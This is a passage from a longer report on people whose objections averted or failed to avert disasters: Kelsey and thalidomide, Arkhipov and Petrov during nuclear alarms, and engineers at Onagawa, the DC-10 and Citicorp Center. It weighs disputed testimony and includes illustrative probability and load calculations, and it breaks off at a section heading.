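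At least 10,000 children worldwide were born with malformations from thalidomide, about 5,000 of them in West Germany, and many more died in the womb, according to *The Duogynon controversy and ignorance production in post-thalidomide West Germany*. The American figures are less certain. HuffPost's *When Mad Men Met a Sedative* cites a book's figures of 2,528,412 tablets distributed through 1,267 doctors to some 20,000 patients. Seidman's *Protection or Overprotection in Drug Regulation?* says 624 of those patients were pregnant, whereas the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* says at least 207 were. The FDA found 17 affected births. In ten, the mothers had taken tablets from the American trials, and in the other seven they had obtained the drug abroad.

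The count of 17 is probably too low. Kelsey did not claim it was complete, since doctors had handed out tablets casually and nobody could count the miscarriages. The count left only six recognised living survivors in the country, a figure that Scientific American's *Sixty Years Later, and Thalidomide Is Still With Us* calls wrong. US Thalidomide Survivors says in *The True Story of Thalidomide in the US* that 5 million doses entered the country, about twice the number in the Merrell trial. Another company, Smith, Kline & French, had run an earlier trial, giving the drug to dozens of doctors in 1956 and 1957, according to Pulse Uganda's *The Unseen Survivors of Thalidomide Want to Be Heard* (2024).

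### How much did Kelsey prevent?

The O'Neill Institute, a health law centre at Georgetown University, writes that a generation of American children was spared "thanks almost entirely to a single regulator". There is good evidence that American children would have been harmed if the drug had been approved. Merrell sold the same product in Canada for almost a year, and affected children were born there. West Germany had about a third of the American population and about 5,000 affected children, although Germans could buy the drug without a prescription for a time.

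Kelsey's personal contribution is harder to determine. Geismar and Oyama had their own objections, and UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe* also credits "a handful of FDA colleagues". Another reviewer would probably have returned the first application too, but might not have kept refusing for over a year. Kelsey also had less to lose than many dissenters in this report. She regarded bullying by drug companies as part of the job, her superiors let her decisions stand, and President Kennedy gave her a medal.

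When Kelsey first refused the application, she did not know that thalidomide caused birth defects, and she later described her objections as largely theoretical. Delay worked because people in other countries were already taking the drug and their doctors were discovering its effects. If every country had waited and run only the tests that Merrell had run, the defects would have remained undiscovered. Kelsey was also lucky, because a better application might have been approved before November 1961. But she was right that the evidence was inadequate, and that was enough to justify delaying a sedative that few patients urgently needed.

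### The Kefauver-Harris amendments

Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating drug prices and exaggerated claims since 1959, but his reform bill had stalled. In July 1962 Kefauver's side gave the thalidomide story to the *Washington Post*, which put Kelsey on its front page. Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris amendments unanimously that year.

| | Under the 1938 law | After the 1962 amendments |
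|---|---|---|
| If the FDA does nothing | The company can sell the drug after sixty days | The company cannot sell the drug |
| What the company must show | The drug is safe | The drug is safe and does what the company claims |
| Tests on people | Practically no supervision | The company first files its earlier results and a test plan with the FDA |
| Patients in tests | Doctors need not tell them that the drug is experimental | They must give consent |

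Companies already had to supply evidence of safety before 1962, but a drug could go on sale if the FDA was too slow or timid to object before a deadline. The amendments removed the deadline, so a drug of uncertain safety stayed off the market until the FDA approved it. (Before the *Challenger* and *Columbia* disasters, NASA managers did the opposite and expected engineers to prove danger rather than safety.) The amendments also required companies to show that a drug worked, using "substantial evidence" from well-controlled studies rather than testimonials.

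The requirement to prove effectiveness had little to do with thalidomide, which was an effective sedative. Econlib's *Two Thalidomide Disasters* quotes Charles Hooper and David Henderson, who argue that the law would have done little or nothing to prevent the tragedy and has since caused more deaths by keeping useful drugs from patients. They are right that the FDA had kept thalidomide off the market under the old law. But the new controls on testing directly addressed how thalidomide had reached Americans.

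### The cost of delaying good drugs

The economist Sam Peltzman made the best-known case against the amendments in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). He found that companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical drugs a year from 1951 to 1962 and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To separate the law's effect from other causes, he used data up to 1962 to build a model that predicted the number of new drugs from the size of the market and spending on doctors. The model predicted about 41 a year after 1962, so he attributed the whole fall to the amendments.

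Having fewer new drugs would do no harm if the missing ones were useless. Peltzman reasoned that if companies had been misleading doctors about new drugs, sales of those drugs would have dropped as doctors learned from experience. Sales had barely dropped before 1962, so he concluded that there had been little waste for the law to prevent. As Seidman summarises the figures, consumers saved about $100 million a year by avoiding ineffective drugs, but lost $300–400 million through fewer drugs and less information, plus about $50 million through weaker competition. Peltzman compared the net loss to a tax of 5–10% on drug purchases.

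Peltzman measured a drug's worth by its sales, an approach open to challenge. At Senate hearings in 1973, Senator Gaylord Nelson pointed out that doctors often prescribed a drug that most experts thought they should hardly ever use. Peltzman had also checked expert opinion, and one check gives the law some support. By his reading of the American Medical Association's evaluations, 16 of 80 drugs from 1960–62 were of doubtful value, compared with 9 of 94 from 1964–70. He judged the difference too uncertain to change his conclusion.

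The FDA replied that the number of important new drugs had stayed steady for 22 years and that Americans lacked no valuable drug "known to be safe and effective". Seidman thought this defence was nearly circular, because the FDA decided which drugs counted as known to be safe and effective. A later reply, *The Political Demand for FDA's New Drug Approval Process*, makes a stronger point: without a referee, companies that run cheap, poor trials can outcompete those that run good ones. Doctors would then have less reliable evidence about every drug.

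Peltzman's 1973 article does not cover safety, but in a longer study he weighed occasional disasters like thalidomide against delays to major advances. He suggested that Americans would probably be better off accepting more risk to get those advances sooner. Seidman calls that analysis highly speculative, because nobody knew how many disasters or advances to expect. William Wardell, a pharmacologist, compared actual drugs in Britain and the United States and also concluded that American caution had done more harm than good. In 1974 the head of the FDA's drug bureau appeared with him before the Senate and retracted the agency's earlier denials that the United States lagged in new drugs.

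One cause of that lag was a reviewer with similar power to Kelsey's. FDA staff told Seidman that a single official could block heart and circulation drugs, and that he distrusted what companies told him and thought there were already enough drugs. The agency approved no new heart or circulation drugs between 1968 and 1972. FDA Commissioner Alexander Schmidt later said that hearings criticising approvals were too frequent to count, but that he could not find one that had investigated a failure to approve a drug.

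## Two nuclear alarms: Vasily Arkhipov in 1962 and Stanislav Petrov in 1983

Frances Kelsey had more than a year to ask for better evidence, but two Soviet officers had only minutes. In October 1962, Vasily Arkhipov helped to calm a submarine captain who had reportedly called for a nuclear torpedo. In September 1983, Stanislav Petrov told his superiors that a satellite warning of American missiles was false. Both men probably helped to stop a dangerous mistake. Admirers credit each of them with saving the world, but other obstacles also stood between each mistake and a nuclear war, and the witnesses to Arkhipov's part contradict one another.

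### Submarine B-59

On 1 October 1962, four diesel submarines left the Soviet far north for the Cuban port of Mariel. Arkhipov, their brigade's chief of staff, sailed on B-59 under its captain, Valentin Savitsky. Each boat carried 22 torpedoes, one of which had a nuclear warhead of 10 to 15 kilotons, roughly the power of the Hiroshima bomb. The US Navy did not know about the warheads. On 22 October, President Kennedy announced a blockade of Cuba to stop deliveries of Soviet missiles, and the navy began hunting the submarines.

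A diesel submarine must regularly run its engines in air to recharge its batteries, so the American ships could wait for the boats' batteries to run down. Arkhipov described the conditions on board in a 1997 conference paper, *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations*. The boats were built for cold seas, and temperatures inside reached 50°C, or 60–65°C near the engines. Carbon dioxide rose to several times the normal level, drinking water ran short and sailors fainted. Contact with Moscow was unreliable, so the officers followed the crisis through bits of American public radio.

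The Americans signalled submarines to surface by dropping practice depth charges, explosives about the size of hand grenades. According to the National Security Archive (2012), a research institute, the State Department sent the Soviet Foreign Ministry a notice explaining the signal, but the submarine captains later said they never received it. Peace News reports instead that the message reached B-59 before it dived on 25 October. Even a crew that knew the signal might have struggled to recognise it. John Peterson, a lieutenant on the destroyer *Beale*, recalled that his shipmates resented using only practice charges and packed live grenades into toilet-roll tubes, which held the pins down until the grenades had sunk close to the hull.

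The captains' orders left a lot to their judgment. Stricker's *Cuban Missile Crisis* quotes Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the four boats, recalling an admiral's three cases for using the nuclear torpedo: if the Americans holed the hull under water, if they holed it on the surface, or if Moscow gave the order. The admiral then suggested that the captains use the nuclear weapons first and work out what to do afterwards. Some Soviet commanders reportedly thought the boats should have used their weapons rather than let the Americans force them to surface, so a captain who surfaced without firing risked disapproval at home.

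### What the witnesses said

American deck logs show that B-59 surfaced among its pursuers on the evening of 27 October, but no comparable record exists of what the officers said to each other. The story first appeared in a Russian newspaper in 1995, based on interviews with Vadim Orlov, who led the boat's radio-intercept team. A longer version, translated as the National Security Archive's *Recollections of Vadim Orlov (USSR Submarine B-59)*, appeared in 2002. The other main accounts come from Arkhipov, Ketov, and two other B-59 officers, Anatoly Leonenko and Viktor Mikhailov, whose memories the historian Serhii Plokhy used in his book *Nuclear Folly*.

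| Witness | Where he was | What he described |
|---|---|---|
| Orlov | On B-59 | While the boat was submerged, Savitsky ordered the nuclear torpedo made ready. He then consulted Arkhipov and the political officer, Ivan Maslennikov, and decided to surface. |
| Arkhipov | On the conning tower with Savitsky | After the boat surfaced, an aircraft blinded the men on the tower and fired past them. Savitsky could not give any orders until he could see again. |
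| Ketov | On another submarine | After the boat surfaced, Savitsky ordered a dive and called for the nuclear torpedo. Arkhipov called him back. |
| Leonenko and Mikhailov | Below, on B-59 | Savitsky gave the order twice, once submerged and once after surfacing. |

Orlov remembered about four hours of explosions and a final blast stronger than the rest. Savitsky could not reach the General Staff, and in Orlov's account he shouted that war might already have begun and that the crew would sink all the American ships rather than disgrace the navy.

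The second alarm came while the submarine was on the surface. American aircraft flew 20–30 metres above the tower with searchlights on, firing cannon and dropping flares. In Ketov's version, Savitsky thought he was under attack and tried to go below, but a signals officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling. Plokhy adds that Gary Slaughter, a young officer on the destroyer *Cony*, was flashing an apology for the aircraft's behaviour. Arkhipov told Savitsky about the signal, and Savitsky calmed down and had the signals officer reply.

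These accounts disagree about how close the crew came to firing. The National Security Archive (2022) concludes that Savitsky's order on the surface never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo. According to *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Burr and Blanton, 2002), the other submarine captains did not believe he would have given such an order. But in Plokhy's version, as Arms Control Wonk's *Another Book on the Cuban Missile Crisis* recounts it, the crew opened the torpedo doors and Savitsky later had them closed.

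Arkhipov's own account is the hardest to interpret. He mentioned nuclear weapons only when quoting the title of the 1995 article, which he despised as an attempt to discredit the Soviet forces, and he claimed no part in calming Savitsky. He did say that a captain in Savitsky's position might have dived by instinct, and that once the boat was under water nobody would have asked whether the aircraft had been aiming at it. "That is war," he said. The National Security Archive reads this as implicit confirmation of the story. That reading is plausible, because he was defending the navy's reputation and had reason to leave out a captain's panic, but it is still an inference. The captains' draft report from December 1962, which Arkhipov probably wrote, does not mention any incident on B-59 either. The captains may have concealed the incident, or it may have been less serious than Orlov remembered.

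Ketov was on a different boat, and none of Orlov, Leonenko and Mikhailov saw the exchange on the tower. Komarov (2022), a Russian history of the submarines' voyage, complains that many published accounts contain conjecture that no document supports. Three men aboard Savitsky's boat said that he panicked and moved to use the torpedo, so that part is still fairly well supported. The details of how Arkhipov changed Savitsky's mind are much less certain.

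### Did Savitsky need Arkhipov's consent?

National Geographic's *You and Almost Everyone You Know Owe Your Life to This Man* (2016) gives the popular version, in which a captain could fire only if all three senior officers on board agreed, and Arkhipov alone refused. Svetlana Savranskaya, the historian who has done most to collect the Soviet evidence, partly supports this account. In a 2022 article on the National Security Archive's site, she told a journalist that two other officers would have had to confirm Savitsky's order.

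The nuclear-policy analyst Michael Krepon wrote in *Vasili Alexandrovich Arkipov* (Arms Control Wonk, 2010) that the three officers had privately agreed that, if they could not reach Moscow, they would fire only if all three consented. When he later reviewed Plokhy's book, he noted that Plokhy did not confirm the vote.

Orlov said that Savitsky consulted the other two, but did not mention a vote. None of the three cases Ketov remembered included anyone else's consent. On a third submarine, B-130, the captain ordered his torpedoes prepared, but the officer guarding the nuclear one told him that he could not arm it without permission from headquarters.

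Arkhipov had a veto if the unanimity rule existed; otherwise, his objection worked because Savitsky listened. Either way, he had some standing, since he held the same rank as Savitsky and was chief of staff of the whole brigade, although later writers often wrongly call him its commander. He may also have had a good argument. The Lawrence Journal-World reported in 2002 that he told Savitsky the condition for firing, a ruptured hull, had not been met. That argument would have relied on the captain's own orders and not just tried to calm him, but Orlov's published recollection does not include the exchange.

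### How close B-59 came to war

Thomas Blanton, then director of the National Security Archive, said in 2002 that Arkhipov "saved the world". That is literally true only if, without Arkhipov, Savitsky would have fired, the torpedo would have worked, and the United States would have answered with a wider nuclear attack.

The last step is the most plausible. Burr and Blanton write that the Americans would have responded with nuclear weapons, and American carriers had nuclear depth charges on board. The earlier steps are more doubtful. Only the officer assigned to the torpedo had the keys needed to load it, and Savitsky's order may never have reached him. Orlov himself thought an accident, caused by exhausted men and failing machinery, was a bigger danger than a deliberate launch.

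Two other boats allow a rough comparison, because American forces also brought B-36 and B-130 to the surface. Arkhipov was on neither boat, and neither captain fired, although the draft report even includes a claim that the Americans had fired a torpedo at B-36 and missed. B-130's captain, Nikolai Shumkov, later said he had ordered his torpedoes prepared to impress the political officer and never meant to use the nuclear one, "because we would go up with it if we did". So most captains in this position probably held back without help. But neither case matches the moment on B-59's tower when a blinded captain was trying to dive because he believed the war had started.

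Savranskaya (2005) concluded in *New sources on the role of Soviet submarines* that such pressures might have led Soviet captains to consider nuclear weapons more than once. Arkhipov deserves credit for correcting one captain's misreading before the boat submerged, after which nobody could have seen the American signals. Slaughter, who sent the apology, and the man stuck in the stairway also deserve some of the credit.

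### The warning of 26 September 1983

Nobody disputes that the alarm sounded in Petrov's case or that he reported it as false, so the account does not depend on reconstructing a conversation. People do dispute what would have happened if he had reported an attack.

Petrov was a lieutenant colonel and engineer on duty at Serpukhov-15, a bunker south of Moscow that received data from Oko, the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites. The satellites looked for the infrared light given off by a rising missile's hot exhaust. Clouds and ground also reflect infrared sunlight, which a sensor looking straight down can mistake for a missile. As Pavel Podvig explains in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (2002), Oko's designers had the satellites view the American missile fields from the side, almost along the edge of the Earth. A missile climbing above the atmosphere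 would then stand out against black space. Each satellite followed an elongated orbit and could watch the fields for only part of the day, so several had to take turns.

Oko had entered service only the year before, and relations with the United States were very bad. On 1 September, a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, killing all 269 people aboard.

Shortly after midnight, a siren sounded and a screen in front of Petrov showed the word "launch". The computer rated the warning as highly reliable. Within minutes it reported four more missiles, and the display changed to a warning of missile attack. An American missile would take about half an hour to arrive, so Soviet leaders would have had only a few minutes to decide whether to launch their own.

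Petrov's job was to assess the data and report to his superiors, who would inform the military and political leadership. He could not launch anything himself. He telephoned to report a false alarm while the system was still showing an attack, then waited to find out whether he was right.

Petrov later explained his reasons in interviews, including one with David Hoffman for the *Washington Post* article *I Had a Funny Feeling in My Gut* (1999). His training had taught him to expect a massive first strike, and five missiles would leave the Soviet Union able to retaliate. He knew that Oko was new and did not fully trust it. Operators watching the satellite's visual images could not see a missile, and ground radars had not detected one. The lack of a radar detection was weak evidence at first, because radars cannot detect missiles beyond the horizon and would not have picked up real ones until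 several minutes later.

Geoffrey Forden's *Reducing a Common Danger* (2001) traces the signal to sunlight on high clouds. Just after the autumn equinox, the sun, the satellite and an American missile field lined up so that the clouds reflected unusually strong light into the sensor. The satellite's sideways view usually avoided such reflections, but not in this alignment. Engineers rewrote the software, and the Soviet Union later added satellites that watched from a different angle.

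### Petrov's reasoning as a calculation

Bayes' rule shows how much the number of missiles should have changed his mind. It needs three quantities, and the values here are illustrative guesses, not historical estimates:

- *a*, the chance of a surprise attack on a given night, before any alarm: 1 in 10,000.
- *s*, the chance that the system would show only five missiles if an attack were real: 1 in 50.
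- *f*, the chance that, on a night without an attack, a new system would fail and show about five missiles: 1 in 2,000.

The probability that the attack is real is then:

P(attack) = *a* × *s* / (*a* × *s* + (1 − *a*) × *f*)

The first product, *a* × *s*, is 1 in 500,000. The second is almost exactly 1 in 2,000. A false alarm is therefore about 250 times as likely as an attack, which leaves a 0.4% chance that the missiles are real.

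The answer depends heavily on *a*:

| Chance of attack that night, before the alarm | Chance that the attack is real, after five missiles appear |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.004% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4% |
| 1 in 100 | 29% |
| 1 in 10 | 82% |

An officer who thought war unlikely could dismiss the alarm with some confidence, but one who believed, weeks after the airliner was shot down, that there was a 1 in 10 chance of an American strike that night should have concluded from the same screen that an attack was probably under way. Petrov told the BBC in 2013 that he had put the odds at about even. With these values of *s* and *f*, even odds correspond to a prior of 1 in 41, so either he was very worried about an attack or he trusted his other evidence less than this example assumes.

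The result also depends on the other two guesses. If Soviet planners had expected a war to open with a few missiles aimed at their leaders, *s* might be 1 in 2, and the 0.4% would become 9%. If Oko had given this kind of false alarm on only one night in a million, the answer would be 67%. Petrov's knowledge that the system was immature therefore mattered as much as his point about the five missiles.

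The right decision for Petrov depended on the consequences of a mistake as well as the probability of an attack. If he wrongly reported an attack, his superiors might start preparing an irreversible response. Wrongly reporting a false alarm would lose his country some of the few minutes it had to respond, but the radars would reveal the mistake. He could reasonably accept that second risk without being certain the alarm was false.

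### Would a different report have started a war?

In 2006, when a citizens' group honoured Petrov in New York, Russia's mission to the United Nations said that no single person could have started or prevented a nuclear war. It said a decision to launch required confirmation from several sources, including radars and satellites. The mission had an interest in making Soviet command sound safe, but its point about radar is strong, because no missiles were coming and the radars would have continued to show none.

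Petrov's own account also supports the sceptics. He told Hoffman that the warnings had come so quickly that an alert had already gone automatically to the General Staff. He therefore could not have kept the alarm from his superiors, but he added a specialist's judgment that it was false.

Bruce Blair, a former American missile officer who studied nuclear command, nevertheless called the 1983 incident the closest the United States had come to accidental nuclear war. He doubted that frightened leaders with only minutes to decide would wait for every check. Nobody can test that, because Petrov reported a false alarm and the leaders never had to decide. If he had reported an attack, the most likely result would have been some very dangerous minutes followed by a stand-down. Even a small chance of a worse result would make his report valuable, but that is a weaker claim than saying he alone prevented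 a war.

Petrov's superiors praised him at first. Then investigators questioned him intensively, and he received a reprimand for failing to keep the log during the alarm, when he had a telephone in one hand and an intercom in the other. He thought that rewarding him would have embarrassed the people responsible for the faulty system. He moved to a less sensitive post and soon left the army. The false alarm became public only in the 1990s. Arkhipov retired as a vice-admiral, with his part in the B-59 incident still secret.

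### What Arkhipov and Petrov had in common

Both men were already part of the decision-making process. Arkhipov was standing a few steps from the captain, and Petrov's superiors were waiting for him to phone in his assessment. Neither had to find an audience or get past a hostile manager, as most dissenters do, and neither needed public support. An equally perceptive sailor in B-59's engine room could have done very little.

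Arkhipov and Petrov also had grounds for doubt independent of the alarm. Savitsky had heard explosions and seen flashes, which fitted an attack, but Arkhipov could see that the gunfire was passing beside the boat and that the Americans were signalling. Petrov's computer repeatedly displayed its warning as reliable, but the repetition added little evidence, since a single fault could produce all five launch reports. His knowledge of American strategy and of Oko's defects gave him reasons to doubt the warning.

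Finally, both men chose actions they could still correct. If the Americans had opened fire after B-59 signalled back, Savitsky would still have had his torpedoes, although a surfaced submarine is easier to sink. If Petrov had been wrong, the radars would have detected the missiles. Others could accept their judgment more easily because neither man was asking anyone to give up the ability to respond.

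It is less clear how much their individual character mattered. Petrov told the BBC that his colleagues were all professional soldiers who had learned to give and obey orders. He believed the outcome might have been different with one of them on duty, but none of them ever faced that alarm.

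## Engineers and costly design changes, 1968–1978: Onagawa, the DC-10 and Citicorp Center

Arkhipov and Petrov only had to persuade their superiors to wait. Engineers who find a weakness in a design usually have to ask for money, and the failure they fear may be decades away or never happen. Between 1968 and 1978, three engineers asked for costly changes. Yanosuke Hirai wanted a Japanese nuclear plant to stand on higher ground, and the company paid for it. Dan Applegate warned that cargo doors on the DC-10 airliner would open in flight, but his employer feared the bill for fixing them, and 346 people died when one blew out. William LeMessurier concluded that a New York skyscraper he had helped design could fall in a storm. The owner repaired it in secret, although later research suggests the repair may have been unnecessary.

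### Onagawa and Fukushima Daiichi

In 1968 the Tohoku Electric Power Company was planning a nuclear plant at Onagawa, on Japan's north-east coast. Large tsunamis had struck that coast in 1896 and 1933, and the Jogan tsunami of 869 had reached kilometres inland across the Sendai plain. But from its survey of historical records, the company estimated that a tsunami at the site would be only about 3 metres high.

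Hirai, a former vice-president of the company, sat on a committee that considered how high to build the plant. According to The Mainichi Daily News' *Onagawa nuke plant saved from tsunami by one man's strength, determination* (2012), he was apparently the only person on the project who pushed for 14.8 metres. Many colleagues thought 12 metres was enough and mocked his figure, but he prevailed through his authority and drive. Hirai also expected the sea to retreat before a tsunami, so he made sure the plant could still draw cooling water when that happened. A reactor needs cooling even after it shuts down because its fuel keeps producing heat.

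On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake sent a tsunami about 13 metres high against Onagawa, the closest nuclear plant to the earthquake's source according to JAIF, a Japanese nuclear industry association. The earthquake had lowered the ground by about a metre, which left the site roughly 80 centimetres above the water. If the company had built at 12 metres, about 2 metres of water would have covered the site. Sasagawa and Hirata (2012) report in *Tsunami evaluation and countermeasures at Onagawa Nuclear Power Plant* that some equipment was damaged but all the reactors shut down safely.

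The wave far exceeded the highest tsunami the company had anticipated, according to The Japan Times' *Onagawa plant safety inadequate* (2011). The site stayed above the wave because its builders had left a large margin over their estimate. Even so, seawater came in through the intake side, flooded basement rooms at one of the three reactors and disabled the cooling equipment for two of its emergency diesel generators.

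Hirai's personal role is less well documented than the height of the site. The Mainichi profile appeared about forty years after the decision, when Onagawa's survival had made it famous, and the word "apparently" qualifies its main claim. The profile also describes the 14.8 metres as a breakwater, whereas Obonai and Watanabe, in *Onagawa nuclear power station which have overcome the 3.11 earthquakes*, give it as the height of the site. Tohoku Electric credits the committee, which included outside experts and settled on about 15 metres. Both accounts could be true if Hirai persuaded the others. *Nuclear Safety Culture in TEPCO and Tohoku Electric Power Company* (2014) compares the companies' attitudes to safety. If Tohoku Electric was already cautious, Hirai may have met less resistance than the profile suggests.

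The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) built the Fukushima Daiichi plant farther south in the same period. It also started from a tsunami estimate of about 3 metres, but it cut a 35-metre bluff down to 10 metres for the reactor buildings, partly because pumping seawater up to a higher site would have cost more. In 2008 TEPCO's engineers used a government earthquake forecast to calculate that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres there, and they expected to start work on defences. Executives instead asked an engineering society to study whether the forecast was sound. The company had built no new sea wall when the tsunami of March 2011 flooded the plant and cut off its power, and three reactors melted down.

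In 2008, TEPCO's engineers therefore had to prove that a seawall was needed, and an uncertain forecast was not enough to get one built. Kiyoshi Kurokawa, who chaired an independent investigation for Japan's parliament, called the accident "a profoundly manmade disaster". The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2014) opens its comparison of the plants with this quotation.

Japanese courts have disagreed about whether the executives should have acted. In July 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered four of them to pay the company about 13 trillion yen, finding that they could have foreseen the danger and made the buildings watertight. In March 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the acquittal of two former executives on criminal charges, and in June 2025 the Tokyo High Court reversed the District Court's ruling. In a separate case in June 2022, the Supreme Court ruled that the government was not liable,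 because a wall designed for the 2008 estimate would probably not have stopped the much larger tsunami that struck. Acting on the estimate might therefore have reduced the harm but not prevented it.

### The DC-10's cargo door

Air inside an airliner in flight pushes outwards on its doors. Many aircraft doors are larger than their frames, so the pressure holds them shut, like plugs. The DC-10's rear cargo door opened outwards, so its latches had to hold it shut against the pressure.

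An electric actuator closed the latches by turning a rod called a torque tube, which swung hooks around fixed rollers on the frame. If the hooks passed a point called over-centre, cabin pressure pushed them further shut. If they stopped short, it pushed them towards opening, and only the actuator and its fittings held the door. A worker then pulled down an outside handle that slid locking pins behind the latches. The pins should have jammed if the latches were out of place, but the linkage could bend, so a worker could force the handle down and the door would look secure from outside even though it had not latched.

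Losing a cargo door would have been less dangerous if the cabin floor had been stronger or better vented. When the door blew out, air rushed from the hold while the cabin above was still at almost full pressure. A pressure difference of a fifth of an atmosphere puts a load of about two tonnes on each square metre of floor. The floor collapsed into the hold, and the cables and hydraulic lines that controlled the tail ran through its beams.

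Time's *Debacle of the DC-10* recounts that a DC-10 door blew off during ground tests in 1970. On 12 June 1972, an American Airlines DC-10 lost a door in flight near Windsor, Ontario. The plane was at about 11,750 feet, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 1973). Air & Space Magazine's *A Tale of Two DC-10s* reports that two of the four cables to the tail elevators had snapped and the tail engine was idle, so the captain, Bryce McCormick, raised the nose by pushing the wing engines' throttles forward. He landed the plane with no deaths.

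Investigators understood the danger within weeks. That July, the NTSB's *Safety Recommendations A-72-97 & 98* (1972) called for a lock that nobody could close on an unlatched door, and for vents to relieve the pressure on the floor. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) could have made changes compulsory by issuing an airworthiness directive. But it also had a duty to promote the industry, and a public directive would have helped Lockheed, which sold a competing airliner. According to *DC-10 Case*, the head of the FAA instead made a "gentleman's agreement" that let the manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, handle the problem through bulletins sent only to DC-10 owners.

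One bulletin, dated a week after the Windsor incident, called for inspection ports in the cargo doors. Another aimed to stop the torque tube from bending, so that a worker could not force the handle closed. Design News' *Designed for Disaster* mentions a third, which replaced undersized wiring to the motor that closed the door, but none of the three strengthened the floor.

### Applegate's memo

McDonnell Douglas had subcontracted the fuselage and cargo doors to Convair, a division of General Dynamics, where Applegate was director of product engineering. On 27 June 1972, fifteen days after the Windsor incident, he wrote a memo to his superior J. B. Hurt, who managed Convair's support for the DC-10. He argued that a series of changes since 1968 had made the latches less safe, and that the 1970 tests had already shown what a sudden loss of pressure would do to the aircraft. He wrote that cargo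 doors would come open over the next twenty years, and that "I would expect this to usually result in the loss of the airplane" (quoted in MiGFlug's *Turkish Airlines 981*).

His prediction could come true even if the door rarely failed. Suppose, as an illustration, that a door opened on one flight in a million, and that 300 aircraft each made 1,000 flights a year for twenty years. They would make 6 million flights, and about six doors would open. A failure that seems rare to one crew can therefore be almost certain to happen somewhere in a fleet.

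Applegate used liability as a reason to act. He worried that Convair would have to pay if an aircraft crashed and, according to Design News, felt that McDonnell Douglas was setting up his company to take the blame. Hurt accepted the facts but argued that liability was a reason not to propose changes. If Convair proposed them, McDonnell Douglas might say that Convair had admitted fault and should pay for them. The bill would be large because aircraft would have to be grounded to change the door and floor properly. Convair's management decided not to press the matter, and Applegate did not take it to the FAA or the public.

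This could happen even if neither company believed the DC-10 was safe, because each had a reason to wait for the other to propose a repair. The first to do so might have to pay for it. Applegate had unusually strong evidence, a failed ground test and a matching failure in flight, but more evidence could not settle which company would pay.

On 3 March 1974, a Turkish Airlines DC-10 took off from Paris with a rear door that had not latched. According to the FAA, the actuator shaft had extended 277.5 millimetres instead of 297, so the hooks had not moved over-centre, and a badly adjusted switch had turned off the cockpit warning light too early. The door blew out, the floor collapsed, and the pilots lost control. All 346 people on board died. The aircraft lacked the part that should have stopped anyone from forcing the door handle, although the manufacturer's records showed that workers had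 fitted it.

The FAA issued a directive after the crash. Its amended text, *AD 74-08-04* (1975), required inspection ports in all DC-10 cargo doors "prior to further flight" and cited the same bulletin that McDonnell Douglas had sent to owners in June 1972.

### LeMessurier's discovery

The Citicorp tower in Manhattan, which opened in 1977, stands on four nine-storey columns, one under the middle of each side. The columns could not go under the corners because a church occupied one corner of the block. Diagonal steel braces in large V shapes, called chevrons, carry loads from the corners to the columns. LeMessurier, the structural engineer, had designed the braces with welded joints.

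*The Fifty-Nine-Story Crisis* (Morgenstern, 1995), a New Yorker article that relied heavily on LeMessurier's own account, first made public that the tower might have been in danger. In May 1978 LeMessurier heard that the builders had used bolts instead of welds, which didn't worry him because bolts were a normal substitute. In June a student telephoned to ask about the columns, and LeMessurier decided to use the building in his class at Harvard. For the class, he calculated the effect of a quartering wind, which strikes two sides at once. The city's building code required him to check only winds that struck one side squarely.

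He found that a quartering wind increased the load by 40% in half of the braces. Simple geometry gives the same figure. A diagonal force of 100 is equivalent to forces of about 71 against each of two neighbouring sides, and a brace that resists both carries about 141.

The effect on the bolts was much larger. Wind tries to pull the joints apart, while the weight of the building presses them together, and the bolts only have to resist the difference:

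tension on bolts = pull from wind − compression from weight

If the wind pulls with a force of 100 and the weight presses with 75, the bolts carry 25. When a quartering wind raises the pull to 140, the weight does not change, so the bolts carry 65. That is 2.6 times as much, an increase of 160%. Morgenstern reports the two percentages but not the loads, so 100 and 75 are simply round numbers in the ratio that produces them. The closer the weight comes to balancing the wind, the larger the effect:

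| Compression from weight | Tension at a wind pull of 100 | Tension at a wind pull of 140 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 140 | 40% |
| 50 | 50 | 90 | 80% |
| 75 | 25 | 65 | 160% |
| 90 | 10 | 50 | 400% |

Engineers normally add a safety margin to such joints for this reason. But these joints had too few bolts, because LeMessurier's New York staff had classed the braces as trusses instead of columns, which exempted them from the margin, and had considered only winds that struck one side of the building squarely.

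In late July, LeMessurier consulted Alan Davenport, whose laboratory in Canada had tested a model of the tower in a wind tunnel. Davenport's team told him that the increase could exceed 40% when a storm made the building vibrate. LeMessurier then worked through the results joint by joint and found that the weakest joint was on the thirtieth floor. He calculated that a storm strong enough to break it and bring down the tower had a 1 in 16 chance of occurring in any year. The tower's tuned mass damper, a 410-ton concrete block that reduced swaying, lowered the chance to 1 in 55, but it needed electricity, which a storm might cut off. Over ten years, those odds amount to a 48% chance of collapse without the damper and 17% with it.

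### The students and the disputed bolts

Popular versions of the story credit a student with finding the flaw. The student who called LeMessurier was probably Lee DeCarolis, then a first-year architecture student in New Jersey. In *Citicorp Building*, DeCarolis recalls telling LeMessurier that his professor thought the columns were in the wrong place, but says he knew nothing about quartering winds or bolts. Diane Hartley, an engineering student at Princeton, raised quartering winds while writing a thesis on the tower, but she spoke to a different engineer. According to KVIA, a Texas television station, nobody knows for certain whether that engineer passed her question on.

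LeMessurier's colleagues also disputed parts of his account. Kremer's *(Re)Examining the Citicorp Case* quotes Robert McNamara, who managed the project in LeMessurier's Cambridge office, as saying that LeMessurier had considered quartering winds during the design and decided they did not matter. McNamara also said the two of them had discussed the switch to bolts, which saved $250,000, and that their office had approved it. MIT's *The Right Stuff* likewise says that LeMessurier approved the change. If these accounts are right, LeMessurier was responsible for more of the error than he admitted, although he still reported it.

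### The secret repair

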